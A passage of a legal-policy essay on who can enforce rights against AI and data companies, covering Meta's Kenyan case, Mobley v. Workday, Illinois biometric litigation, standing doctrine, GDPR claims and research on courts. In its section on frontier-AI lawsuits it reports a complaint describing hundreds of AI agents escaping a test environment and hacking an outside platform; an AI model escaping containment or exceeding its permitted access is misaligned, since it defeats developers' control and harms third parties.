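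Some courts have enforced constitutional rights directly against private parties. Kenya's 2010 constitution makes the Bill of Rights binding on "all State organs and all persons". The High Court used it in 2013 against a country club whose directors had reserved the golf committee for men. In 2023, the employment court relied on it to protect a woman whose employer had dismissed her for missing a budget meeting on her day of worship. In South Africa, the Constitutional Court has held that a private school couldn't expel children without giving due weight to their right to education. Scholars picked these cases to show that the clauses work, so we can't infer from them how often claims fail or whether other clubs and schools changed their rules. The defendants were also local, and the judges could easily see what each had done wrong.

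A Kenyan case against Meta, which owns Facebook, is a harder test. In December 2022 two men and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, filed a constitutional petition over posts during the war in Ethiopia. In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), the High Court of Kenya recounts their allegations that Facebook's algorithm recommended hate speech and incitement to Kenyan users, and that Meta's failure to remove such posts cost lives. They invoke the rights to life, dignity, privacy and equality, among others, and ask for two funds totalling £1.8 billion, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *£2bn Meta court case over Ethiopian hate speech clears legal hurdle* (2025).

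Meta argued that the Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction. On 3 April 2025, more than two years after the filing, a judge ruled that they did. A lawyer for one of the petitioners said this was because the moderation decisions originated in Kenya (allAfrica, *The Algorithm Increases Harmful Content's Reach, Raising Exposure*). The judge also sent the case to a larger bench because it raised new questions about digital rights and corporate accountability (Global Freedom of Expression, *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness*, 2025). The ruling did not decide whether Meta had violated anyone's rights. It shows that a broad clause can get a foreign developer into court without any statute on algorithms, but it leaves judges to work out almost everything else, including what a recommendation algorithm must do to respect dignity.

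Frantziou finds the clearest clauses in young constitutions of the Global South, written after dictatorships. Most of the largest AI developers are based in the United States or China, where people cannot sue a company over a breach of the constitution in this way. The strongest constitutional duties therefore tend to exist in countries with relatively little power over these companies.

### Does the evidence about governments apply to companies?

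The cross-country studies found that most declared rights have little effect on governments, which no one can force to obey their own constitutions. Companies, however, can be forced to comply. If a court fines a headset maker and it refuses to pay, officials can seize its bank account or its stock. One customer with a good lawyer can start this process, without thousands of other customers agreeing that the company did something wrong.

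The finding that free speech clauses don't noticeably restrain governments is only weak evidence that a statute on brain recordings won't restrain companies. But the state still has to pass the statute and pay people to enforce it, and no one can easily force it to do either. A constitutional clause that tells parliament to protect mental privacy is a government's promise about its own conduct, and the cross-country studies measured whether governments keep such promises.

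Brazil's 1988 constitution gave public servants the right to strike within limits that a law would set. Congress still had not passed that law in 2007, when the Supreme Court ruled in cases that unions had brought. The court applied the private-sector strike law to public servants until Congress acted. The right took effect after 19 years because unions went to court for it, and headset users have no similar organizations.

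Governments may be better at enforcing rights against companies than against themselves. Rulers may lose power if they stop jailing critics, but they lose very little by making a headset company encrypt its files. This argument is weaker where a government wants the company's business or data, or has no power over the company.

Governments that want an AI industry have a motive to legislate lightly. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size instead of by how risky their use was. He also noted in his veto message that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. It is impossible to know how much this influenced him, but legislators in any state that hopes to attract such companies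 face the same consideration.

Governments can also gain from the breach itself. In 2021 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it bought phone location data from commercial brokers. It didn't believe it needed a warrant, because it thought the constitution's limits on seizing data didn't cover buying it. If headset makers collect recordings that the police want, the government will have a reason not to enforce the duty against them. Enforcement would again require the state to restrain itself, so the pessimistic evidence about governments applies after all.

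The most obvious gap in enforcement is companies based abroad. A court can seize only what is within its reach, and a company that sells headsets by post from another country may have no office, staff or bank account in the buyer's country. A company with a large local business has more to lose, but it can also withdraw. When Canada required the biggest platforms to pay for news, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there in August 2023, while Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year. Small countries presumably get more withdrawals like Meta's than deals like Google's, which is a reason for them to legislate jointly, as the EU's members do.

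### When several companies share one decision

Even a legislature that is willing to bind companies has to decide which ones. An AI product often involves several companies before it affects anyone. One company trains a general model. Another builds a product on it, such as a tool that ranks job applications. An employer buys the product, chooses the settings and uses it on applicants. Similarly, a headband that detects tired lorry drivers involves a manufacturer, perhaps a separate company whose software turns the signal into a fatigue score, and a haulage company that decides how to act on the score.

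Each company can plausibly blame another. The employer can argue that it didn't design the ranking and can't see how it works. The product maker can argue that it didn't reject anyone. The model developer may not even know that anyone uses its model for hiring.

American courts are now working through this problem in *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform from 2017 onwards and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Some of the jobs required a personality test, which he argues was likely to reveal his depression.

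Federal law prohibits discrimination by an employer and by "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. In July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), allowed the case to continue on the theory that employers had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to Workday, which would make it their agent. The judge had asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly programmed its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about this would not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable either, the judge reasoned, then nobody would be. (The employer could still face a claim of *disparate impact*, which concerns practices that disadvantage a group without a sufficient business reason and doesn't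 require intent.)

The court decided only that Mobley's theory was plausible enough to proceed. In June 2026 the judge reached a similar result under California's anti-discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday is directly responsible under that law for its own part in hiring decisions, whether or not its customers are liable. Applicants who live outside California can also rely on the law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California.

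Workday still contests the point. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that, in filings of 10 November 2026, Workday described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday added that two companies had built the three features at issue and that each customer turns on and configures them. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim and that on 9 March 2027 the court will hear Workday's request to break up the group. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

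The case concerns a vendor and its customers, but suppose the vendor had built its tool on a general model from a third company. Whom an applicant could reach would then depend heavily on the kind of right she relied on:

| What the applicant relies on | Employer | Maker of the screening tool | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US constitutional right to equal protection | Only if it is a public body | Almost never | No |
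| German constitutional right, through private law | Yes, if employment or contract law supplies a rule to interpret | Perhaps, through the law on wrongful harm | Unlikely |
| Kenyan or South African constitutional right, applied directly | Yes | Perhaps, if the court extends the duty that far | Perhaps, but the link is hard to prove |
| State's duty to protect | No, the claim is against the state | No | No |
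| US anti-discrimination statutes | Yes, above a minimum size | Yes, if it acted as the employer's agent | Probably not |
| White House blueprint of 2022 | No | No | No |

The employer is the easiest party to reach under most of these laws, and the easiest for the applicant to find, since she knows who turned her down. Putting the whole duty on the deployer also stops an employer from blaming its software. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 does something close to this by barring employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. An employer that is responsible for its tools has a reason to ask hard questions before buying them.

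But the employer may get no useful answers, because the vendor usually holds the test results and may not have to hand them over. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday disclose its bias-testing data to the plaintiffs, because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). A small company buying a subscription is unlikely to learn more than the plaintiffs did.

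More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, according to the company. If deployers have the duty, each of them must check the same product, even though the vendor could fix a fault for all of them at once. But a vendor can't foresee every setting a customer will choose, so a duty on the vendor alone would let employers misuse a sound tool. The EU's AI Act addresses this by giving separate duties to the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it. The law could also let the injured person claim full compensation from either one and leave the two to divide the cost by contract, as it often does when two people cause the same accident.

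Whichever party a drafter chooses, it is safer to define the duty-holder by what it does than by what kind of business it is. Congress wrote "any agent" into its employment laws decades before anyone sold software that rejects job applicants, and the words were broad enough for a judge to apply them to that software. A mental privacy law that bound only "headset manufacturers" would miss the company that writes the app. A law that bound anyone who collects, analyses, sells or acts on a person's neural data would cover the manufacturer, the app company and the haulage firm that acts on the data, and none of them could avoid the duty by blaming the others.

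## Who can sue: standing, private claims and organisations

Once a law says who owes a duty, someone must be able to bring a claim to enforce it. *Standing* is the legal requirement that determines who may sue, and a *private right of action* lets individuals sue over a breach of a statute without waiting for a public authority. Legislators often leave this right out. About twenty American states have general consumer privacy laws, but only California's lets individuals sue, mostly over data breaches. Under the other states' laws, a customer whose data a company sold without permission can complain to the state attorney general, who decides whether to act.

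### Three states with similar biometric laws

Biometric privacy is a good test of what a private right of action adds, because three states adopted similar rules but gave the power to sue to different people. Illinois passed the first, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), in 2008, after Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint, went bankrupt and its customers didn't know who might buy their prints. The act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and face and hand scans, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The act doesn't mention brain recordings. Before collecting any covered data, a company must give people written notice and obtain their written release. Texas and Washington later passed looser versions.

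| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2008 | 2009 | 2017 |
| Who can sue | Any person "aggrieved" | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Money for a breach | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if intentional or reckless, paid to the person | Up to $25,000, paid to the state | Civil penalties, paid to the state |
| First case | 2015 | 2022 | Apparently none |

The Illinois sums are *statutory damages*, a fixed sum the company owes for each breach without the plaintiff having to prove how much she lost. A plaintiff who can prove a larger loss can claim that instead, and if she wins she can also recover her lawyers' fees.

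For seven years almost nobody used BIPA, and then the courts had to decide who counted as "aggrieved" and could therefore sue. In 2014 a 14-year-old boy gave his thumbprint to activate a Six Flags season pass. His mother, Stacy Rosenbach, sued because no one had given them a written explanation or asked for a release. She did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused the print, and an appeals court ruled that a purely technical violation was not enough. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that the act gives people a right to control their biometric data, and that a company takes that control away when it skips the notice and the release. It also noted that private lawsuits were the act's only means of enforcement, so making people wait for a worse injury would defeat its purpose.

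Law firms' counts of BIPA suits differ, but they show a few hundred at most before the ruling and well over a thousand since. Most of the defendants were employers whose staff clocked in with a fingerprint. The largest payments came from technology companies. Facebook paid $650 million over software that suggested names for faces in photos, in a settlement that a judge approved in February 2021. Google paid $100 million over a similar feature in Google Photos, and TikTok paid $92 million to a class that included users in other states.

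Few people seem to have systematically studied whether companies now behave differently, so the evidence is a handful of product decisions. In November 2021, nine months after the settlement, Facebook shut down its face recognition system and said it would delete more than a billion face templates. But the company cited public concern and unclear regulation, and it had other reasons to want good publicity that autumn. Decisions that affect only certain states are better evidence, because a general change in public mood can't explain them. Sony chose not to sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognizes faces, in Illinois. In 2018 Google withheld a feature that matched selfies to museum portraits from users in Illinois and Texas, and in 2022 Meta switched off some face filters in the same two states. These companies avoided the law by withholding products or features, which protects people's faces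 but doesn't show that companies ask permission more often.

The Texas law influenced Google in 2018 although the state had never enforced it. Texas also provides the strongest evidence that a right can be effective without private lawsuits. Its attorney general sued Meta in February 2022 over the same face tagging, and in July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion in a deal that also settled claims about location tracking and private browsing. Texas obtained about $45 per resident from Meta and $44 from Google, compared with about $50 and $8 in Illinois. One determined attorney general thus roughly matched what the Illinois plaintiffs won from Meta and far exceeded what they won from Google, without small businesses having to pay over poorly documented time clocks.

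The order of events weakens this evidence. Texas left its law unused for 13 years, then sued Meta a year after private lawyers had won the Illinois settlement, when Facebook had already closed the feature. The money went to the state, so the people whose faces Facebook scanned received nothing directly. In Washington, where only the attorney general can enforce the 2017 law, that office does not appear to have brought any public cases under it, partly because the legislature excluded data derived from photographs. A law that only an attorney general can enforce may be very costly for a large company to break, but that depends on the priorities of one office.

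### One payment per scan or per person

In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court greatly increased the damages available under BIPA by deciding, four votes to three, that every scan was a separate violation. Workers at the hamburger chain scanned a fingerprint to open their pay slips and use the computers. At $1,000 a scan, someone who scanned in and out of 250 shifts a year for five years would be owed at least $2.5 million. White Castle estimated that it could owe about 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. The majority suggested that judges could award less than the full amount and invited the legislature to reconsider the law. White Castle later settled for about $9.4 million.

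The legislature amended the act in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, as Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains. The hypothetical worker's claim fell from $2.5 million to $1,000, or up to $5,000 if the employer acted intentionally or recklessly. The amendment did not specify whether it applied to the hundreds of suits already under way.

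Most federal trial judges thought the BIPA damages amendment did not apply to pending cases, though Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) describes them as unanimous. On 1 April 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, a federal appeals court reversed three of these decisions. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, the court reasoned that the amendment applied to pending cases because it changed only the remedy, not the standard of liability. Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) says the ruling supports defendants who argue that a judge may award less than the statutory sum. Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* raises the possibility that it will also send cases out of federal court. Federal courts can generally hear an individual's state-law claim only if it is worth more than $75,000, so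 a $1,000 claim would fall short. The Illinois Supreme Court has the final word on Illinois law and could still read the amendment differently.

Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision* tells Illinois businesses that they "can breathe easier", which is true for employers but much less true for a company with millions of users. The class in the Facebook case had about 6.9 million members, so even one $1,000 payment each would have come to $6.9 billion, more than ten times what the company paid. A drafter worried about ruinous awards can therefore limit damages to one payment per person and still give a large developer a strong reason to comply.

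### Lawyers' fees and technical breaches

Business groups object that BIPA mostly benefits lawyers. In the Facebook case the lawyers received $97.5 million and each person who filed a claim received roughly $400. Many of the other defendants were nursing homes, warehouses and restaurants that had bought a fingerprint time clock and failed to complete a form, and no one had leaked or sold any fingerprints. Such a company will usually settle even if it has a good defence, because losing would cost so much. California had a similar experience with its general consumer law. Until 2004 anyone could sue on behalf of the public without having lost anything, and one law firm sent large numbers of car repair shops and restaurants claims over trivial breaches, then offered to settle for a few thousand dollars each.

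Supporters reply that nobody would pay a lawyer by the hour to recover $1,000, so without class actions and fee awards there would be no suits. They also deny that a missing release is trivial because, as the court reasoned in *Rosenbach*, people can't change their fingerprints, so learning about a database after a thief has copied it is too late. They add that compliance is cheap, since an employer needs little more than a page of text and a signature, which the 2024 amendment allows to be electronic.

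The complaint about lawyers' fees seems weak in the largest cases. The lawyers who sued Facebook took 15 percent of a fund that would not have existed without them, and about 1.6 million people, more than a fifth of the class, filed claims. The judge had also refused to approve an earlier offer of $550 million. The complaint about small employers is stronger, since a restaurant that buys an ordinary time clock doesn't profit from the breach the way a company that trains software on millions of faces does. That is a reason to let small companies correct a first breach or pay less, but taking away everyone's right to sue would help Facebook too.

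### When a court requires harm

Illinois could let people sue without proof of loss because its own courts hear the cases. The federal constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which the US Supreme Court reads as requiring a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete harm, even if Congress has given her a right to sue.

In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a TransUnion credit report marked his name as a possible match for one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 other people with similar alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court divided the class by five votes to four. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 people to businesses, and they could sue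 because this harm resembled defamation, which courts have long recognized. It had not sent the alerts about the other 6,332 to anyone during the period the case covered. The majority compared those alerts to an insulting letter left in a drawer, and held that these people could not sue over them.

The four dissenters thought that Congress had created a personal right to an accurate file and that a violation of that right was enough to let someone sue. They pointed out that the decision might only move such claims to state courts, which don't have to follow the federal standing rule.

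This has happened to some BIPA claims. The federal appeals court that covers Illinois held in 2020 that collecting a fingerprint without consent is a concrete harm, much like a trespass, but failing to publish a policy on when the company deletes its data is not. Companies usually prefer federal court, so to stay there, some have had to argue that the plaintiff suffered a real injury.

Suppose Congress passed a law on neural data and a headset maker stored recordings without permission but never shared them. Users might well lack standing to seek damages in federal court, like the 6,332 class members in TransUnion v. Ramirez whose misleading credit files were never sent to third parties. Their claim would be stronger if the law treated the breach as an intrusion on the person, and weaker if it treated it only as a failure to give notice. A state legislature has more freedom to let users sue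 in its own courts, unless those courts impose a similar standing rule.

### Compensation in England and the European Union

The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) by interpreting a statute. Richard Lloyd, a former director of the consumer organisation Which?, sued Google for getting around the privacy settings of the Safari browser to track iPhone users in 2011 and 2012. He claimed on behalf of more than four million people, none of whom had asked him to, and suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. His lawyers argued that everyone had suffered the same loss, that of control over their own data. The court unanimously rejected the claim because the data protection act then in force gave compensation for damage caused by a breach, not for the breach itself. Each person would have to show what Google did with their data and how it affected them.

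The court suggested that Lloyd could first ask for a ruling that Google had broken the law, after which individuals could claim compensation. But the ruling itself would have brought in no money, and a commercial funder was financing the case in return for a share of any compensation. The same obstacle affects claims against AI developers. A later claim on behalf of about 1.6 million hospital patients, whose records had gone to Google's AI company DeepMind, failed largely because the patients' circumstances were too different.

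The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a right to compensation for "non-material" damage as well as financial loss. The EU's Court of Justice set out the conditions in 2023, in a case about an Austrian who was upset that the postal service had guessed his political sympathies. He had to prove a breach, some damage and a causal link between them, but the damage did not have to be serious. In September 2025, in a case against the German bank Quirin Privatbank, the court accepted that fear or annoyance can be enough if the claimant proves that the breach caused it. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) describes the first part of that ruling as good for claimants and the second as good for companies.

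National courts have kept the sums small. Ireland's Supreme Court ruled that a man whose financial details had gone to a stranger could sue without first applying to the state's injuries board, but warned that awards for mere distress would be "very, very modest", according to DLA Piper. Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 that about €100 might be right for losing control of data that outsiders had copied from Facebook. England has also become more open to such claims since *Lloyd*. In 2025 its Court of Appeal allowed claims from people whose pension statements had gone to old addresses, even if no one had opened the envelopes, as long as their fear of misuse was reasonable.

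Suppose that a company records someone without permission, shares the recording with no one and causes no financial loss. Her prospects would vary roughly as follows:

| Where she sues | What she has to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois state court, for data that BIPA covers | The breach | $1,000 or more, plus fees |
| US federal court | A harm like those courts have long recognized | Uncertain, and nothing if she fails |
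| English court | Actual distress or a well-founded fear | A small sum |
| Court in an EU country | Actual fear, annoyance or loss of control, caused by the breach | Often about €100 to a few hundred |

A claim for €100 is rarely worth a lawyer's time, and thousands of such claims are hard to combine because each person has to prove how they felt. EU residents therefore have a right to compensation that they can seldom afford to enforce alone.

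### Organisations that act for others

European law partly makes up for this by letting organisations act for individuals. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can authorize a non-profit body to bring a complaint or a court case on their behalf. Each country can also let such bodies act without anyone's authorization. Germany let its consumer federation sue Facebook this way, and in 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed that the federation did not have to identify any affected user. The UK government reviewed this option in 2021 and decided against it, so someone in Lloyd's position could not use it.

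The EU's directive on *representative actions*, in force since June 2023, lets approved organisations ask a court to stop a practice or to make a company compensate consumers. It covers breaches of the GDPR and, through an amendment in the AI Act, breaches of that act too. Each country decides whether consumers must sign up to benefit from a judgment, and a losing organisation may have to pay the winner's costs. Consumer groups in several countries have small budgets, so the directive probably matters most where someone is willing to finance the cases.

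The best-known privacy organisation is noyb, which the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded in Vienna in 2017. Supporters pay for its lawyers, who file complaints for individuals. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) reports that data protection authorities imposed €4.29 billion in GDPR fines between 2018 and 2023, and that €1.69 billion, almost 40 percent, resulted from noyb's litigation. noyb counted its own successes, but anyone can check the largest ones. Nearly €1.6 billion came from two cases against Meta, in which the EU's joint data protection board had to overrule the Irish regulator. Without those two cases, noyb's share would be less than 4 percent. The Meta cases show that one well-informed organisation with a few dozen staff can make a slow regulator act against a very large company, but not that it can do so routinely.

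noyb gives privacy a standing defender, as unions and churches do for their own rights, but like other campaign groups it relies on donations. Regulators also still decide most of its cases, and by noyb's own figures very few complaints lead to a fine.

Some countries open their constitutional courts to almost anyone. In 1981 India's Supreme Court held that a member of the public acting in good faith may sue for people too poor or disadvantaged to sue themselves, and judges have sometimes treated a letter as a petition. K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, used this openness in 2012 to challenge Aadhaar, the national identity scheme based on fingerprints and iris scans. His case led the court to recognize a constitutional right to privacy in 2017. A year later, the court struck down a provision that had let private companies use the scheme to check people's identity. Parliament restored part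 of that permission in 2019, provided customers agree.

Colombia's 1991 constitution gives everyone the *tutela*, a request for urgent protection of a fundamental right. It needs no lawyer, a judge must rule within ten days, and one person can file for another who can't. People can also file one against a private company if they are defenceless against it, as many users of a large platform could be. Colombians file more than half a million tutelas a year, a large burden for the courts. Someone who wanted one recording deleted would be better off with a tutela than with almost any other procedure here. But tutelas usually protect only the person who files, so a company could obey each order and keep everyone else's recordings.

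### Who may sue over frontier AI

Finding a plaintiff is much harder when the harm is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want one order barring the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day they sued, and another stopping AI systems from directing research into more capable ones. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked an outside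 platform. It also quotes the companies' chief executives on the chance of disaster.

No statute gives the public a right to safe AI development, so the plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices in general terms. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint calls five practices unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also call these practices a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the public's health or property.

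In 2004, after abusive suits against car repair shops and restaurants, Californian voters passed Proposition 64. To sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must now have been injured and have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Fear of being killed by a future AI system doesn't qualify. An organisation must have suffered its own loss and can't rely on its members' losses, as the California Supreme Court explained in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*.

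That 2023 case opened another route, because the court accepted staff time as a loss. The doctors' association had spent that time fighting a policy of the insurer Aetna that it believed discouraged doctors from referring patients outside Aetna's network. According to At the Lectern's *Justice Evans's first opinion for the court broadens UCL standing* (2023), the organisation must have had a genuine mission before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the organisation must have spent resources responding to the threat. Money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it doesn't count.

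The November plaintiffs follow this closely. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they say they diverted resources from other planned work to address the harms that each company's models threaten. Public Citizen, which has campaigned for consumers since 1971, can probably show that its mission predates the dispute. The Alliance for Secure AI may have more difficulty showing that it diverted resources, because warning about AI is already its work. The companies will probably argue that the plaintiffs chose to spend the money out of fear of future models, not because of anything the companies sold. The doctors in the Aetna case faced a policy already in force, whereas much of this complaint concerns systems that nobody has built. The hacking incidents help the plaintiffs on this point because they have already happened.

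The AI plaintiffs probably had to sue in a state court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge by anti-abortion doctors' groups to the rules for an abortion pill, holding that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". Federal judges would very likely dismiss the AI plaintiffs' case for the same reason.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of 13 November 2026, one day after the filing, and no company had yet filed a response. A decision that the nonprofits may sue would not settle whether the companies had broken the law.

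California's attorney general and district attorneys can sue under the same law without having lost anything themselves. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. He argues that the company can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The judge had not ruled by mid-November. But after the request, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal. The pause may have had other causes, since the hacking incidents had already embarrassed the company. If the request contributed, it changed a developer's conduct before any ruling. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, seeking, among other things, an order against self-improving models unless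 the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

Customers may have an easier route into court than the general public. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit alleging that four developers coordinated to slow AI development, which may have harmed paying subscribers. American courts readily recognize getting a worse product for one's money as an injury, so standing is easier to establish for a complaint that AI is advancing too slowly than for one that it is advancing too fast.

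## What courts can and cannot do once a case arrives

A right can have a clear duty-holder and a plaintiff with standing and still achieve little if the judges side with the defendant or the defendant behaves much as before. Many lawyers trust independent courts to prevent this. Chilton and Versteeg had already found that most constitutional rights change little by themselves. They then tested whether rights work better in countries with independent courts.

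### Independent courts and written rights

*Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights* (2018) examines nine rights: the three organisational rights (unions, parties and religion), gender equality, freedom from torture, free expression, free movement, education and healthcare. It measures practice for most of these with scores that researchers derive from the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International, and for education and healthcare with government spending as a share of national income. It counts a country as having an "independent constitutional court" if its judges have the top score for independence and can review whether laws are constitutional.

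They matched countries as in their earlier work and added an *interaction term*, which tests whether countries with both the right and the court have better practice than the separate effects of each would predict. In their main analysis, this term was not positive and statistically significant for any of the nine rights. For freedom of movement it was significantly negative, but that is probably an artefact. The estimates were +13.9 for having a court and −13.1 for having both a court and the right. Such large estimates that nearly cancel usually mean the data contained almost no countries with a court but without the right.

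This is weaker evidence against courts than it first appears. For torture, the estimated interaction was 0.48 with a standard error of 0.29, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 1.06, which includes both no effect and a large benefit. The test is also narrow. If judges use statutes or older case law to protect people equally well where the constitution omits a right, the interaction will be zero even though the courts are protecting people a great deal. Chilton and Versteeg acknowledge that countries with independent courts respect rights more in general. The study undermines the hope that a new clause will work because the country has good judges.

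There are four reasons why courts might not help. First, governments can retaliate. Hungary's constitutional court struck down about a third of the laws it reviewed between 1990 and 1995, but after 2010 a new government enlarged the court, appointed its own supporters, removed many fiscal matters from its jurisdiction, and abolished a procedure that had let any citizen bring a case. Second, judges who fear retaliation may avoid confrontation. Russia's constitutional court did this when it protected new religious groups by interpreting a registration law narrowly instead of striking it down. Third, judges tend to agree with the majority, partly because elected politicians appoint them. Fourth, courts are poorly suited to dealing with some violations. Torturers work in secret and usually without a law that a court could annul, while the rights to health and education require money that judges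 don't control.

Retaliation against courts matters less when the defendant is a company, since a headset maker can't pack a court. But a legislature can help a company by changing the law, as Illinois did when it cut biometric damages 18 months after the White Castle ruling. Secrecy is almost as much of a problem with companies. If a company sells brain recordings from its own servers, a judge learns only what the plaintiff can find out.

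### When rulings change practice

The political scientist Charles Epp compared the United States, Canada, Britain and India in *The Rights Revolution* (1998) to explain why some supreme courts began to hear many more rights cases. India had a written bill of rights and judges who invited cases from the public, but Epp found only a weak change there. Britain had no bill of rights at the time, yet prisoners and women won significant cases. He attributed the difference to a *support structure* of organisations that bring cases, lawyers willing to take them, and money to keep them going through several appeals. Chilton and Versteeg object that Epp studied what courts decided without checking whether the decisions changed anything outside court.

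In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), Gerald Rosenberg was pessimistic about what American courts can achieve for reformers. He argued that they face three constraints: constitutional rights cover only some of what reformers want, judges depend on the other branches, and courts have no staff or budget to carry out their orders. His best-known example is school segregation, which the Supreme Court declared unconstitutional in 1954. Ten years later, only about 1 percent of Black children in the eleven southern states attended school with white children. By 1973 the figure was about 91 percent. In between, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act and began giving schools federal money that officials could withhold from segregated districts.

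Michael McCann replied that Rosenberg looked for the effects of litigation in the wrong place. In *Rights at Work* (1994) he studied the campaign for equal pay between jobs mostly done by women and comparable jobs mostly done by men. A public employees' union won such a case against Washington State in 1983 and lost on appeal two years later, but the state still agreed to a settlement with raises worth about $100 million. McCann found that even unsuccessful suits attracted members, frightened employers and strengthened unions' bargaining position. His argument is convincing for pay equity, where a union was ready to use the publicity, but headset users have no union and so depend much more on the court's order itself.

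Landau's *Substitute and Complement Theories of Judicial Review* describes a more general version of this dispute. Some constitutional theorists treat courts and outside political support as substitutes, so that judges are unnecessary where politics already protects a value. Many social scientists who study rights think courts need that support. Two South African rulings fit the second view. In 2000 the Constitutional Court ruled for homeless people in a housing rights case, but the government never fully carried out the decision. In 2002 the court ordered wider access to a drug that prevents mothers from passing HIV to their babies. The government carried out that order, and scholars whom Chilton and Versteeg cite credit the Treatment Action Campaign, which had brought the case and kept pressing the government.

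Latin American health cases suggest that when courts enforce rights one person at a time, the people who gain are those who can get a lawyer. In Brazil, judges routinely order the state to supply a medicine to the patient who sued. Ana Luiza Chieffi and Rita Barata, in a 2009 article on such suits in the city of São Paulo, found that about three quarters of the patients had private lawyers and a similar share came from the three least vulnerable groups of neighbourhoods. Landau likewise concluded that enforcement in Colombia mostly directed money to people who could afford to go to court. But *The Judicialization of Health and the Quest for State Accountability* (2016), by João Biehl and colleagues, examined 1,262 suits in the southern Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul and found mostly poor, older plaintiffs whose lawyers the state provided. Epp would expect this contrast, since the poor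 sued where someone paid for their lawyers.

Colombia's Constitutional Court later tried a broader order. By 2008 Colombians were filing more than 140,000 tutelas a year over healthcare. The court combined 22 of them and told the government to give poor people on subsidized insurance the same benefits as employees, as a 1993 law had already promised. The government equalized the benefits first for children and then, in 2012, for adults. Poor people who had never sued gained far more from this than they could have from thousands of individual orders.

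### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

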